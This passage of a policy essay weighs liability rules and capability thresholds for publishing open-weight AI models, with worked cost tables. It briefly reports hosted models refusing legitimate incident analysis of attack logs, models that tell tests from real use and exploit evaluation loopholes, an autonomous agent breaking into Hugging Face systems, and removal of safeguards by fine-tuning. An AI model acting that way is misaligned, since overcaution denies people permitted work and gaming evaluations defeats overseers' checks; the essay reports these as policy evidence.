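The best-known rulings so far concern hosted chatbots. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway considered a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google over her teenage son's suicide. She refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a Center for Humane Technology statement that includes the plaintiff's lawyer's reaction. Futurism reported that she dismissed some claims about emotional distress but did not accept, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the chatbot as a product. Her ruling meant the remaining claims could succeed if the mother proved her allegations, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care.

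Several rulings in the cases against OpenAI are about procedure. The California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups a number of suits together. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a case about a murder and suicide to go ahead, but the question was whether he should wait for related state court proceedings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Developers also still dispute the duty itself. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

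Another order shows that these cases may transfer poorly to published weights. A woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers his chat logs. A publisher of weights has no account to lock or logs to hand over. If courts decide that reasonable care requires chatbot companies to watch for signs of danger, publishers of weights will learn little about what it requires of them.

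Ramakrishnan lists the first major group of suits against developers of general-purpose models, and none of them is about downloaded weights. A lawyer advising a publisher of weights can use the long history of reasonable care to explain who decides duty and breach, and what evidence is likely to matter, but can't point to a similar release that a court found careful or careless.

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that states may reach different answers, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. A tort case can also take years or even decades. Developers would learn far more from an appeal court's decision on whether a publisher owes a duty to people harmed when a stranger misuses its model than from another settlement over a chatbot. A later decision on breach could show whether courts expect publishers to take the same precautions as hosts.

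### What putting the duty in a statute would change

Even if SB 1047 had required exactly the care that negligence law already requires, developers could have faced more legal risk, because the Attorney General could have sought penalties and injunctions without waiting for a victim to sue.

Supporters can reply that states already take AI companies to court. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight more state attorneys general announced suits on 14 October 2026, and that many of the claims resemble those the states had brought against Meta. These cases show that public enforcement does not depend on a law like SB 1047. But they target a company that deals directly with consumers, and the same laws might be harder to use against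 a developer whose published weights a criminal had misused.

A statute could also remove one of the protections that Ramakrishnan values. A judge in a common-law case can rule that the developer owed no duty to the victims of misuse. SB 1047 would have imposed the duty itself, so a judge could hardly have dismissed the Attorney General's claim on that ground. The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs, who could have cited a breach of its testing or record-keeping rules as evidence of negligence.

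More exposure is not necessarily a fault. Ramakrishnan warns that liability by itself discourages companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, because what they find may help a future plaintiff. He therefore thinks the country urgently needs regulation before harm occurs as well as lawsuits afterwards. SB 1047 would have required tests and records, which would have made it harder for a developer to protect itself by not looking for dangers. Whether the extra enforcement would have gone too far depends on how often injured people would have sued successfully without it.

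The worked example shows how stronger enforcement and a clearer standard could interact. It uses the same assumptions as before, including the publisher's $9 million limit on care.

| Legal standard and enforcement chance (q) | Publisher's cost ($ million) | Host's cost ($ million) | Extra cost of openness ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 13, q = 0.5 | 11.46 | 11.46 | 0 |
| 5 to 13, q = 0.8 | 13.00 | 12.66 | 0.34 |
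| 8 to 10, q = 0.8 | 13.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 to 9, q = 0.8 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

The first two rows, which come from the earlier table, represent negligence law with moderate enforcement and the same law with stronger enforcement.

In the third row, the statute also makes the standard clearer without changing its average. The host can now spend $10 million and be certain of winning. The publisher can still spend only $9 million, which leaves it with an even chance of being in breach, so only the host saves money from the greater clarity. If the clearer range is just $1 million lower, as in the last row, the publisher can satisfy any court and the penalty on openness disappears.

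SB 1047 would have resembled one of the last two rows, depending on what the state's guidance said and whether courts compared publishers with hosts.

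## The case for capability thresholds instead

A legislature could give publishers of model weights more certainty by replacing the reasonable-care standard with a fixed limit on what a published model can do. Newsom leaned toward this approach in his veto message by asking for rules based on evidence about AI systems' abilities. The benefits of such a rule would have to justify the work of writing it, and someone would have to set the limit at the right level.

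### When a rule is worth writing

In his 1992 article, Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the law's content in advance. It costs less to apply, since people need less legal advice and courts have less to decide. Rules are also easier to obey, since someone facing a standard may misjudge what it requires or decide that finding out costs too much.

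A legislature has to write a rule only once, but the rule saves effort every time someone uses it. Kaplow therefore chooses between rules and standards mainly by how often a situation arises. Millions of people drive on the same roads every day, so it makes sense to work out a speed limit in advance. When situations are rare and differ each time, it often takes less work to wait and let a court decide the few that lead to a dispute.

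A clear rule can be worth its cost even though major open releases are rare compared with car journeys. Suppose that designing a test of dangerous abilities costs $30 million, and that a clear rule saves $1 million in legal costs on each major release. Counting only legal costs, a standard looks better, because the rule would take 30 releases to pay for itself. At ten releases a year that is three years, by which time the test may be obsolete. But if one developer in twenty would misjudge the standard and publish a model that does $100 million of avoidable harm, a rule that prevented those mistakes would save another $5 million per release on average and pay for itself after five releases.

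Courts can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, because each decision tells later developers more about what the law requires. This works badly when nobody can reverse the early mistakes. A court in 2031 may know how dangerous a model turned out to be, but the developer needed to know when it published the weights in 2027. Irreversibility makes it more valuable to know the law beforehand. It also makes a bad rule more harmful, since a threshold that is too lenient permits dangerous releases that nobody can undo.

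### How a capability threshold would work

A capability threshold for open release would need four steps:

1. A regulator names a dangerous capability. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's own safety policy, includes finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find.
2. The regulator fixes a test and a score. It might give the model 50 programs with flaws that are not publicly known, and draw the line at ten working attacks.
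3. Testers modify the model as an attacker would, for instance by fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards and improve its hacking, and then run the test.
4. If the modified model scores below the line, the developer may publish the weights.

The third step matters far more for published weights than for a hosted model, which a regulator could test with the host's safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Testing a model as released would therefore be most misleading for the largest models.

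The regulator also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on bypass tools that others have published, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A model might stay below the threshold after a hobbyist fine-tunes it for a weekend but cross it after a professional team works on it for six months. Tse and colleagues argue for testing against the strongest attackers, because their altered versions of the model may reach everyone else.

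A threshold can also have a middle band. Tse and colleagues propose a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged release or access limited to approved users, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. A model goes into the green zone only if its risk stays acceptable after malicious fine-tuning.

SB 1047 used a compute threshold to determine which developers it covered. A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, so it knows early whether the law applies. But the threshold does not determine what a covered developer may publish, which SB 1047 left to the reasonable-care standard. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. OpenAI researchers warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the company's "High" level of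 dangerous capability.

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that it would exempt most open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in ability and risk that they should not all face the same assessment. The developer of a small translation model could show in an afternoon that it cannot attack software, whereas a duty of reasonable care leaves some doubt about every release.

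### The lines developers and the EU already use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology, chemistry or hacking needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers it to outsiders. For published weights, those safeguards would have to survive fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model for harm, and that OpenAI published both models' weights in 2025 only after concluding that the larger one still stayed below High.

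Meta sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and Meta will deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta applies the same standards to open and hosted models, but they can be harder to meet for open models, because monitoring might reduce a hosted model's risk to moderate when no available safeguard could do the same for published weights. Meta also promises to update its published risk report if it releases the weights of a model it previously hosted.

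Tse and colleagues go further and set a lower threshold for open models, though they do not give a score. Under this threshold, an ability that Meta or OpenAI might accept in a model available only through an interface could rule out publishing the model's weights. They also observe that nobody working on international AI governance has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights.

The EU uses both kinds of threshold. Like SB 1047, its AI Act uses training compute to decide who is covered. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

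Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has each company define its own risk tiers by what its models can do. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a template policy based mainly on the Code. In the template, the duty to protect unreleased weights from theft no longer applies if a model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain nothing. OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to fit the EU and Californian rules. It has tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

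None of these documents gives a publisher a bright line. Meta has no fixed set of tests, OpenAI's framework leaves out the details of its tests, and the EU's tiers differ from company to company. The documents show that large developers can base release decisions on capability thresholds, but the companies apply those thresholds to themselves and can change them.

### What tests can miss

It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. A model may fail to show an ability because testers used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little fine-tuning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues say the same of tests that only question a model and read its answers. Altering the weights to bring out the worst behaviour gives a better idea of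 the upper limit.

Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish testing from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good safety score may not predict what a model does after release. Some methods for testing safeguards also make the safeguards look more durable than they are. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

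Supporters of thresholds can reply that juries would have to rely on the same tests, since a developer's main evidence of care in a negligence trial would be its test results. A vaguer legal standard would not improve that evidence. A regulator can also allow for testing error. If a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60, and tests may understate its ability by up to ten points, the regulator should set the threshold at 50. Some safe models with true scores in the fifties would then fail, but developers could still release them later if testing improves, whereas they could not withdraw a dangerous model after release.

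A reasonable-care standard has one advantage that better testing cannot remove. Suppose a model passes every required test, but an engineer has seen it do something alarming that the tests do not cover. The standard requires the developer to take that warning seriously, while a pure threshold would let it release the model anyway. California avoids this problem with speed limits by letting juries find a driver negligent even if the driver was under the limit. A legislature could do the same for AI, but passing the tests would then no longer give the developer the certainty that a threshold is meant to provide.

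### Aiming just below the line

People tend to bunch at a clear legal limit, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model predicts. Bunching is harmless if the limit is in the right place and developers get below it by making their AI models safer. A company that removes hazardous virology papers from its training data so that the model fails a biology test has done what the regulator wanted.

The same company might instead train the model to fail only the questions in the test, or give its testers a week when they need two months. Keeping the questions secret would make the first tactic harder. Regulators could also have outsiders do the fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Such audits cost money and create new places where someone could steal an unreleased model.

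Capability thresholds are harder to set when models' scores lie close together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested practical biology knowledge, its larger gpt-oss model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best hosted model. The best models, open and hosted, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If a regulator set the threshold at expert level on such a test, a few lucky answers could decide whether a company may publish its model. A harder test might separate the models better, but the regulator would need one before the next generation of models reached the top of the scale.

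### The same score can mean different risks

The most difficult objection to capability thresholds is that a model's danger depends only partly on its capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment.

Commey starts by observing that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A state agency might be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, but a small hospital's security team probably can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would therefore have a substitute even if the developer withheld its model. Publishing it would give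 the model's capabilities to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, and to nearly all the opportunistic criminals, who had little chance of finding a substitute.

Whether publication does more good than harm then depends on how much damage each group can do or prevent. Commey compares hosting, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each option is best under some plausible estimates of those amounts, even though the model's ability is the same in every case.

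Early access for defenders, which would fit Tse and colleagues' yellow zone, helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance of success on Commey's assumptions is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

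If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, a three-month head start works 35% of the time and a one-year head start 64%. No head start raises the chance above 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

One incident shows how open weights can help defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face. Commey reports that the company's staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show how often hosted models refuse such work, or how much GLM 5.2 contributed.

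A model's risk also depends on how much it costs to run. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which puts it beyond most criminals' reach for now. A smaller model with the same hacking score would be more dangerous. Prices can fall quickly. Commey cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading hosted model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

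These facts also make scores go out of date. The institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models performed as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. A threshold that blocks a release in January may serve little purpose by September if a foreign company has published an equally capable model. Better tools can also make an old model more dangerous than it was when it passed testing.

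A regulator could build some of this into the rule. Kaplow separates complexity from vagueness, and a rule can have many conditions and still be clear in advance. For example, the rule could let a developer publish a model that scores above 50 if it scores no more than three points higher than the best model already public. Anyone could check whether a model met that condition. But five releases could raise the limit to 65, even if each added little. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up in this way. Voluntary policies face the same pressure. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

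It is much harder to write a clear rule about society's defences. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh a model's abilities, its likely users and the setting of use against society's capacity to withstand harm. They recommend a "holistic judgment" across all four, without a separate test for each. That is probably a sensible way to think about a release, but a developer who had to satisfy a court's holistic judgment would again face a standard instead of a clear rule.

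### A clear line in the wrong place

A clear standard does not protect open release if it is slightly too strict. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between open and hosted release, a publisher of weights could spend at most $9 million on care. Suppose the law clearly requires $10 million. The host spends $10 million, complies, and pays no damages. The publisher spends $9 million and certainly breaches the standard, so it also pays for the $10 million of expected harm that remains. Its total cost is $19 million, almost twice the host's.

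| Legal standard and enforcement chance (q) | Publisher's cost ($ million) | Host's cost ($ million) | Extra cost of openness ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 9, q = 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| exactly 10, q = 1 | 19.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 5 to 13, q = 1 | 14.00 | 12.96 | 1.04 |
| exactly 10, q = 0.5 | 13.14 | 10.00 | 3.14 |
| 5 to 13, q = 0.5 | 11.46 | 11.46 | 0 |

Moving the clear line by $1 million raises the cost of openness from zero to $9 million, whereas the vague standard adds $1.04 million. The clear line is still worse for openness when the chance of enforcement is only 0.5. The added cost of openness disappears once that chance falls below about 0.3, because the host then ignores the law too.

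Much of the problem comes from making the publisher pay for all the harm. Under incremental damages, the publisher would owe only the $0.91 million of expected harm that the missing care would have prevented. The host would then save nothing by spending the tenth million, and the two forms of release would cost the same. By contrast, a capability threshold that forbids publication above a score of 50 would stop a developer from publishing a model that scores 51, however small the extra danger and however large the benefits to outsiders.

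California recently enacted a specific rule that fitted open software badly. Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act on 13 October 2025, to take effect in January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age or date of birth at account setup and to pass the age range on to apps. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* (Hutnik, VanDruff and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's guide, gives Apple's iOS and Google's Android as examples of the systems it covers.

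Many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, have no central accounts, and some are maintained by volunteers or small nonprofits. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the Act might have forced these projects to redesign how they operate, and that it also seemed to make people responsible for code they had contributed to someone else's system. There was little doubt about what the Act required, but it was written as if every operating system had a company behind it that controlled its users' accounts.

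Open-source groups objected, and the legislature passed an amendment, AB 1856. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) records a final Assembly vote of 69 to 0 and the governor's approval on 10 September 2026, nearly eleven months after he signed the original Act. The amended Act applies only to systems with an account setup feature. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The digital-rights group EFF still disliked the Act but dropped its opposition to the amendment.

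The episode supports specific rules in one respect. Because the requirement was plain, the people it would hurt could spot the problem and get it fixed before the Act took effect. Under a vague duty to protect children, volunteers might have learned only from a lawsuit that a court expected them to check ages.

The legislature could not use the same fix for dangerous AI models. Excluding Linux weakens the age rules only slightly, since most children use commercial systems. But much of the risk from open-weight models comes from the freedom to copy and modify them, so excluding everyone who grants that freedom would exempt the releases that a capability threshold is meant to cover. Slater generally advises basing duties on what each actor knows and controls. On that basis, a publisher could be required to test a fine-tuned version of its model before release, which it can do, but not to monitor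 strangers' computers.

### Who should set the line, and in what words

Developers know most about their models, but they are a poor choice to set a line for everyone because they have a commercial interest in where it falls. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access earns money from restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may do so too freely, because it gains customers or weakens a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

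Legislators are more neutral but slow. They took nearly a year to correct an age rule that few people defended, and open models can catch up with hosted ones in less time. An agency could update a capability test faster, much as SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. The legislature would still decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, since those are political choices, but it would leave the tests and scores to specialists.

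Commey suggests a review after new foreign weights appear, the cost of running models falls sharply, evidence emerges that people are removing safeguards, or promised defences fail to arrive. Tse and colleagues would also have developers repeat the relevant tests after a material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. If each release had to meet only the threshold in force on the day of publication, later changes to the threshold would not expose developers to being judged in hindsight, as Ng feared.

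A capability threshold could still bring the uncertainty back if its wording is vague. SB 1047's spring drafts referred to hazardous capabilities without setting a test for them. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". This resembles a capability threshold but sets no score. It leaves unclear, for example, whether a model that saves a trained biologist two weeks on a two-year weapons project has materially enabled the weapon. Company policies have the same problem. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack or "uniquely enable" it, and on whether the attack would take "significantly less" time or money than before.

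Vague words such as "material" do little harm inside a company, where a senior manager can decide what they mean before the release. If a statute used them, a court would decide what they mean after the release. An agency could prevent this by publishing the score that counts as "material" for each test, and the legislature could make that score binding on the courts. Developers would then know whether they could publish, but any mistake in the score would affect them and the public until the agency changed it.

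## Safe harbours, recklessness tests, strict liability and disclosure duties

A legislature has alternatives to a bare duty of reasonable care and a capability threshold. It can create a safe harbour, which protects developers who complete a list of steps. It can make developers liable only for recklessness, which roughly means going ahead despite knowing of a serious danger they could easily have reduced. It can impose strict liability, under which care is no defence. Or it can require developers to publish what they do about risk, without telling them how careful to be. American legislators have considered all of these since 2024, and the frontier AI laws they enacted rely mostly on disclosure.

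The table applies the liability rules to the developer in the earlier example, which can take at most $9 million of care if it publishes its weights. In this example, enforcement is certain, and open and hosted release cause the same expected harm at the same level of care. Under the recklessness test, a court might demand between $2 million and $4 million of care.

| Liability rule (all figures in $ million) | Publisher's cost | Host's cost | Extra cost of openness | Expected harm if published |
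|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague negligence standard, 5 to 13 | 14.00 | 12.96 | 1.04 | 10 |
| The same, with a safe harbour at 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 10 |
| The same, with a safe harbour at 10 | 14.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 10 |
| Recklessness, 2 to 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict liability | 19.00 | 19.00 | 0 | 10 |

### Safe harbours and private certification

A safe harbour settles the question of breach in advance for developers who qualify and leaves everyone else under ordinary negligence law, so it is less strict than a binding rule. The clear rule at $10 million added $9 million to the cost of openness. A safe harbour at that level adds only $4 million, because a publisher that cannot qualify still has an even chance of satisfying a court. It still favours hosting, because the host saves almost $3 million while the publisher's position does not change.

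In his 2025 paper, Ball proposed a safe harbour run by private certifiers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and annually audit the developers who chose to join. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm from a user's misuse of its model. The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of the model, and under statutes such as civil rights law. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. A developer that ignored an engineer's warning about a danger outside the certifier's tests might therefore still be liable.

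Courts would have to decide what counts as gross negligence, so some doubt about breach would remain, but only about very bad conduct. Ball's main argument for accepting this is that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. He also notes that only about half the money paid out in tort litigation reaches victims. Under his proposal, though, victims of a certified developer's ordinary carelessness would get nothing from that developer.

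Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. Losing protection would be worse for publishers than for hosts, because only a host could respond by withdrawing its model. The statute would need to preserve protection for models released while the certificate was valid, or a publisher could become liable because of its certifier's failings.

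Ball suggests that some certifiers could write separate standards for open models. If those standards required only precautions that a publisher can take, the result would resemble the table's safe harbour at $9 million, and the penalty on openness would disappear. He would also accept a weaker version that gave full protection only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. That version would leave publishers exposed to the catastrophic claims that most worried SB 1047's critics.

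Because the scheme is voluntary, it would appeal mainly to developers who already expect to be held liable. If the chance of enforcement in the example is 0.5, the vague standard costs the developer $11.46 million, so the developer would not spend $12 million to earn a certificate. Developers who expect to escape liability have even less reason to join.

California has enacted a certification law without the safe harbour. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill, SB 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they had intentionally done wrong. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker version from May 2025, under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care. The bill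 stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the next version would change the type of legal protection.

Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A publisher that pays for an audit will have better evidence of care but could still lose. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for approving verifiers, so even this evidence may not be available for some time.

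### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado tried to combine a reasonable-care duty with a safe harbour in a 2024 statute, SB 24-205. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), the statute required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a company carried out the statute's detailed duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise.

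Such a presumption may add little, because in most civil cases the claimant already has to prove a lack of care. It helps the defendant only if the court demands stronger evidence to overcome it. Companies could at least see from Colorado's listed duties what records to produce.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law on several constitutional grounds. One was vagueness. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI listed "reasonable care" among the terms that the statute failed to define adequately. The federal government joined the suit later that month, although the statement from the Justice Department (2026) attacked the law mainly for promoting ideological bias. According to HR Dive (2026), a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement at the request of both sides.

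The legislature replaced the statute before it took effect and before the court ruled on vagueness. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments on which the safe harbour had depended. The new law mainly requires notices, documentation and record-keeping, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October about the detailed rules.

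The case therefore leaves open whether "reasonable care" is too vague for a statute with civil penalties. No company ever relied on the presumption, so Colorado's experience also doesn't show how well it would have worked.

### A recklessness test in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. According to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

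OpenAI supported the bill. The company believed this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework.

The bill would have helped open release more than any safe harbour that demands costly precautions. A publisher can write a protocol and a report as easily as a host can. A publisher that tested its model honestly and missed a danger would not have to fear a jury later calling its tests inadequate. In the table, the recklessness test adds nothing to the cost of openness, because publishers and hosts can both take $4 million of care.

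The drawback of a recklessness test is that developers have no legal reason to take more care than it requires. In the example, expected harm doubles from $10 million to $20 million, and the total cost of care and harm rises from $19 million to $24 million. When enforcement is weak, however, a low standard can work better than a high one. If the chance of enforcement is only 0.2, the developer gives up on satisfying a negligence court and spends $3.47 million on care. Under the recklessness test it spends $4 million, because full protection from liability is worth that price.

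Critics objected that the bill required too little in return for its protection. An Anthropic representative told Munis that the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind is not usually relevant in law when its activities are highly dangerous, and that proving intentional harm through AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the publication requirement very weak and thought Illinois should make developers more liable for extreme events. Munis adds that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans.

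The bill's definition of critical harm also meant that a careless developer could have owed less for causing more damage. Munis gives the threshold as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer whose model caused $900 million of damage could have owed all of it under ordinary negligence law, but would have owed nothing for $1.1 billion of damage unless it had been reckless.

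The recklessness test would also have left publishers with some doubt. Recklessness depends heavily on what the developer knew, and everyone in the industry knows that users can remove an open model's safeguards. If a company's own tests showed that its model could help people build weapons, a plaintiff could argue that publishing the weights was reckless. A company therefore has some reason to skip the most revealing tests, unless the required protocol commits it to running them.

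Munis's experts expected SB 3444 to fail. After three extensions of the bill's committee deadline, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. It never reached a vote of the full chamber.

### Strict liability

Some advocates think developers face too little legal risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about training and safety decisions. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. It also compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which are dangerous even when done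 carefully and already carry strict liability.

The economic model supports part of this argument. If victims can rarely prove a breach, the effective chance of enforcement is low, and the developer takes too little care under any negligence standard. Strict liability would raise the chance of enforcement because victims would no longer have to prove a breach.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12-month period. Universities, end users and companies that only deploy a model are exempt. If several frontier developers contributed to a harmful model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would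 then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

A separate clause makes developers who release open weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any downstream use of the model or any model derived from it. A company that published weights in 2027 would be liable until 2032 for such harm caused by other people's use of them, including use with tools that did not exist at release. Many smaller attacks in one year could also add up to a catastrophe, and the publisher would have no way to count them.

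Strict liability removes the question of breach, so a developer cannot improve its chances in court by adding a safety margin. If enforcement is certain, the developer takes the best level of care. If enforcement is less than certain, it takes too little care, never too much. When the chance of enforcement is 0.5, its spending on care falls to $6.07 million.

Enforcement would remain uncertain because causation would be in doubt. As in a negligence claim, victims would have to trace the harm to the developer's model and show that a rival's model would not have served the attacker as well. The open-weight clause also reintroduces legal uncertainty, because the parties could dispute whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The five-year limit is much clearer, but it ends only the strict liability. The institute's bill leaves negligence claims available, so a publisher could still face one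 in the sixth year.

In the table, openness adds no cost under strict liability because open and hosted release cause equal harm. If the open release causes 20% more harm, strict liability adds $2 million to its cost, equal to the extra harm. A clear negligence standard of $9 million would not reflect that difference.

Strict liability could still prevent worthwhile open releases, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $15 million and benefit outsiders by $10 million. The release is worthwhile because the total benefit of $25 million exceeds the $19 million cost of care and harm. The developer would publish under the vague negligence standard, where it expects to pay $14 million, but not under strict liability, where it expects to pay the full $19 million. If outsiders would gain only $2 million,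 the total benefit would be $17 million, and strict liability would rightly stop a release that the negligence standard would allow.

Hosts can cover part of their liability by charging users more, but a publisher that gives its weights away has no such income. This also weakens the comparison with explosives. A builder who hires a blasting company pays for the blasting, while most people who benefit from an open model pay its developer nothing.

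AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make a developer liable when its model injures someone who was not using it, if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional had a human done it. The developer's own care would not be a defence. Courts would presume that the model had whatever state of mind the claim required, unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill was before the state's Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2025.

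S0358 would apply the test of reasonable care to the model's conduct instead of the developer's. A court would no longer ask whether the company tested enough, but it might still ask whether a careful human would have given the same advice or taken the same action. For a publisher, the answer could depend on what a version of the model retrained by someone else did. AI Frontiers also warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, and that small companies would struggle to follow different liability rules in each state.

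### Disclosure laws in three states

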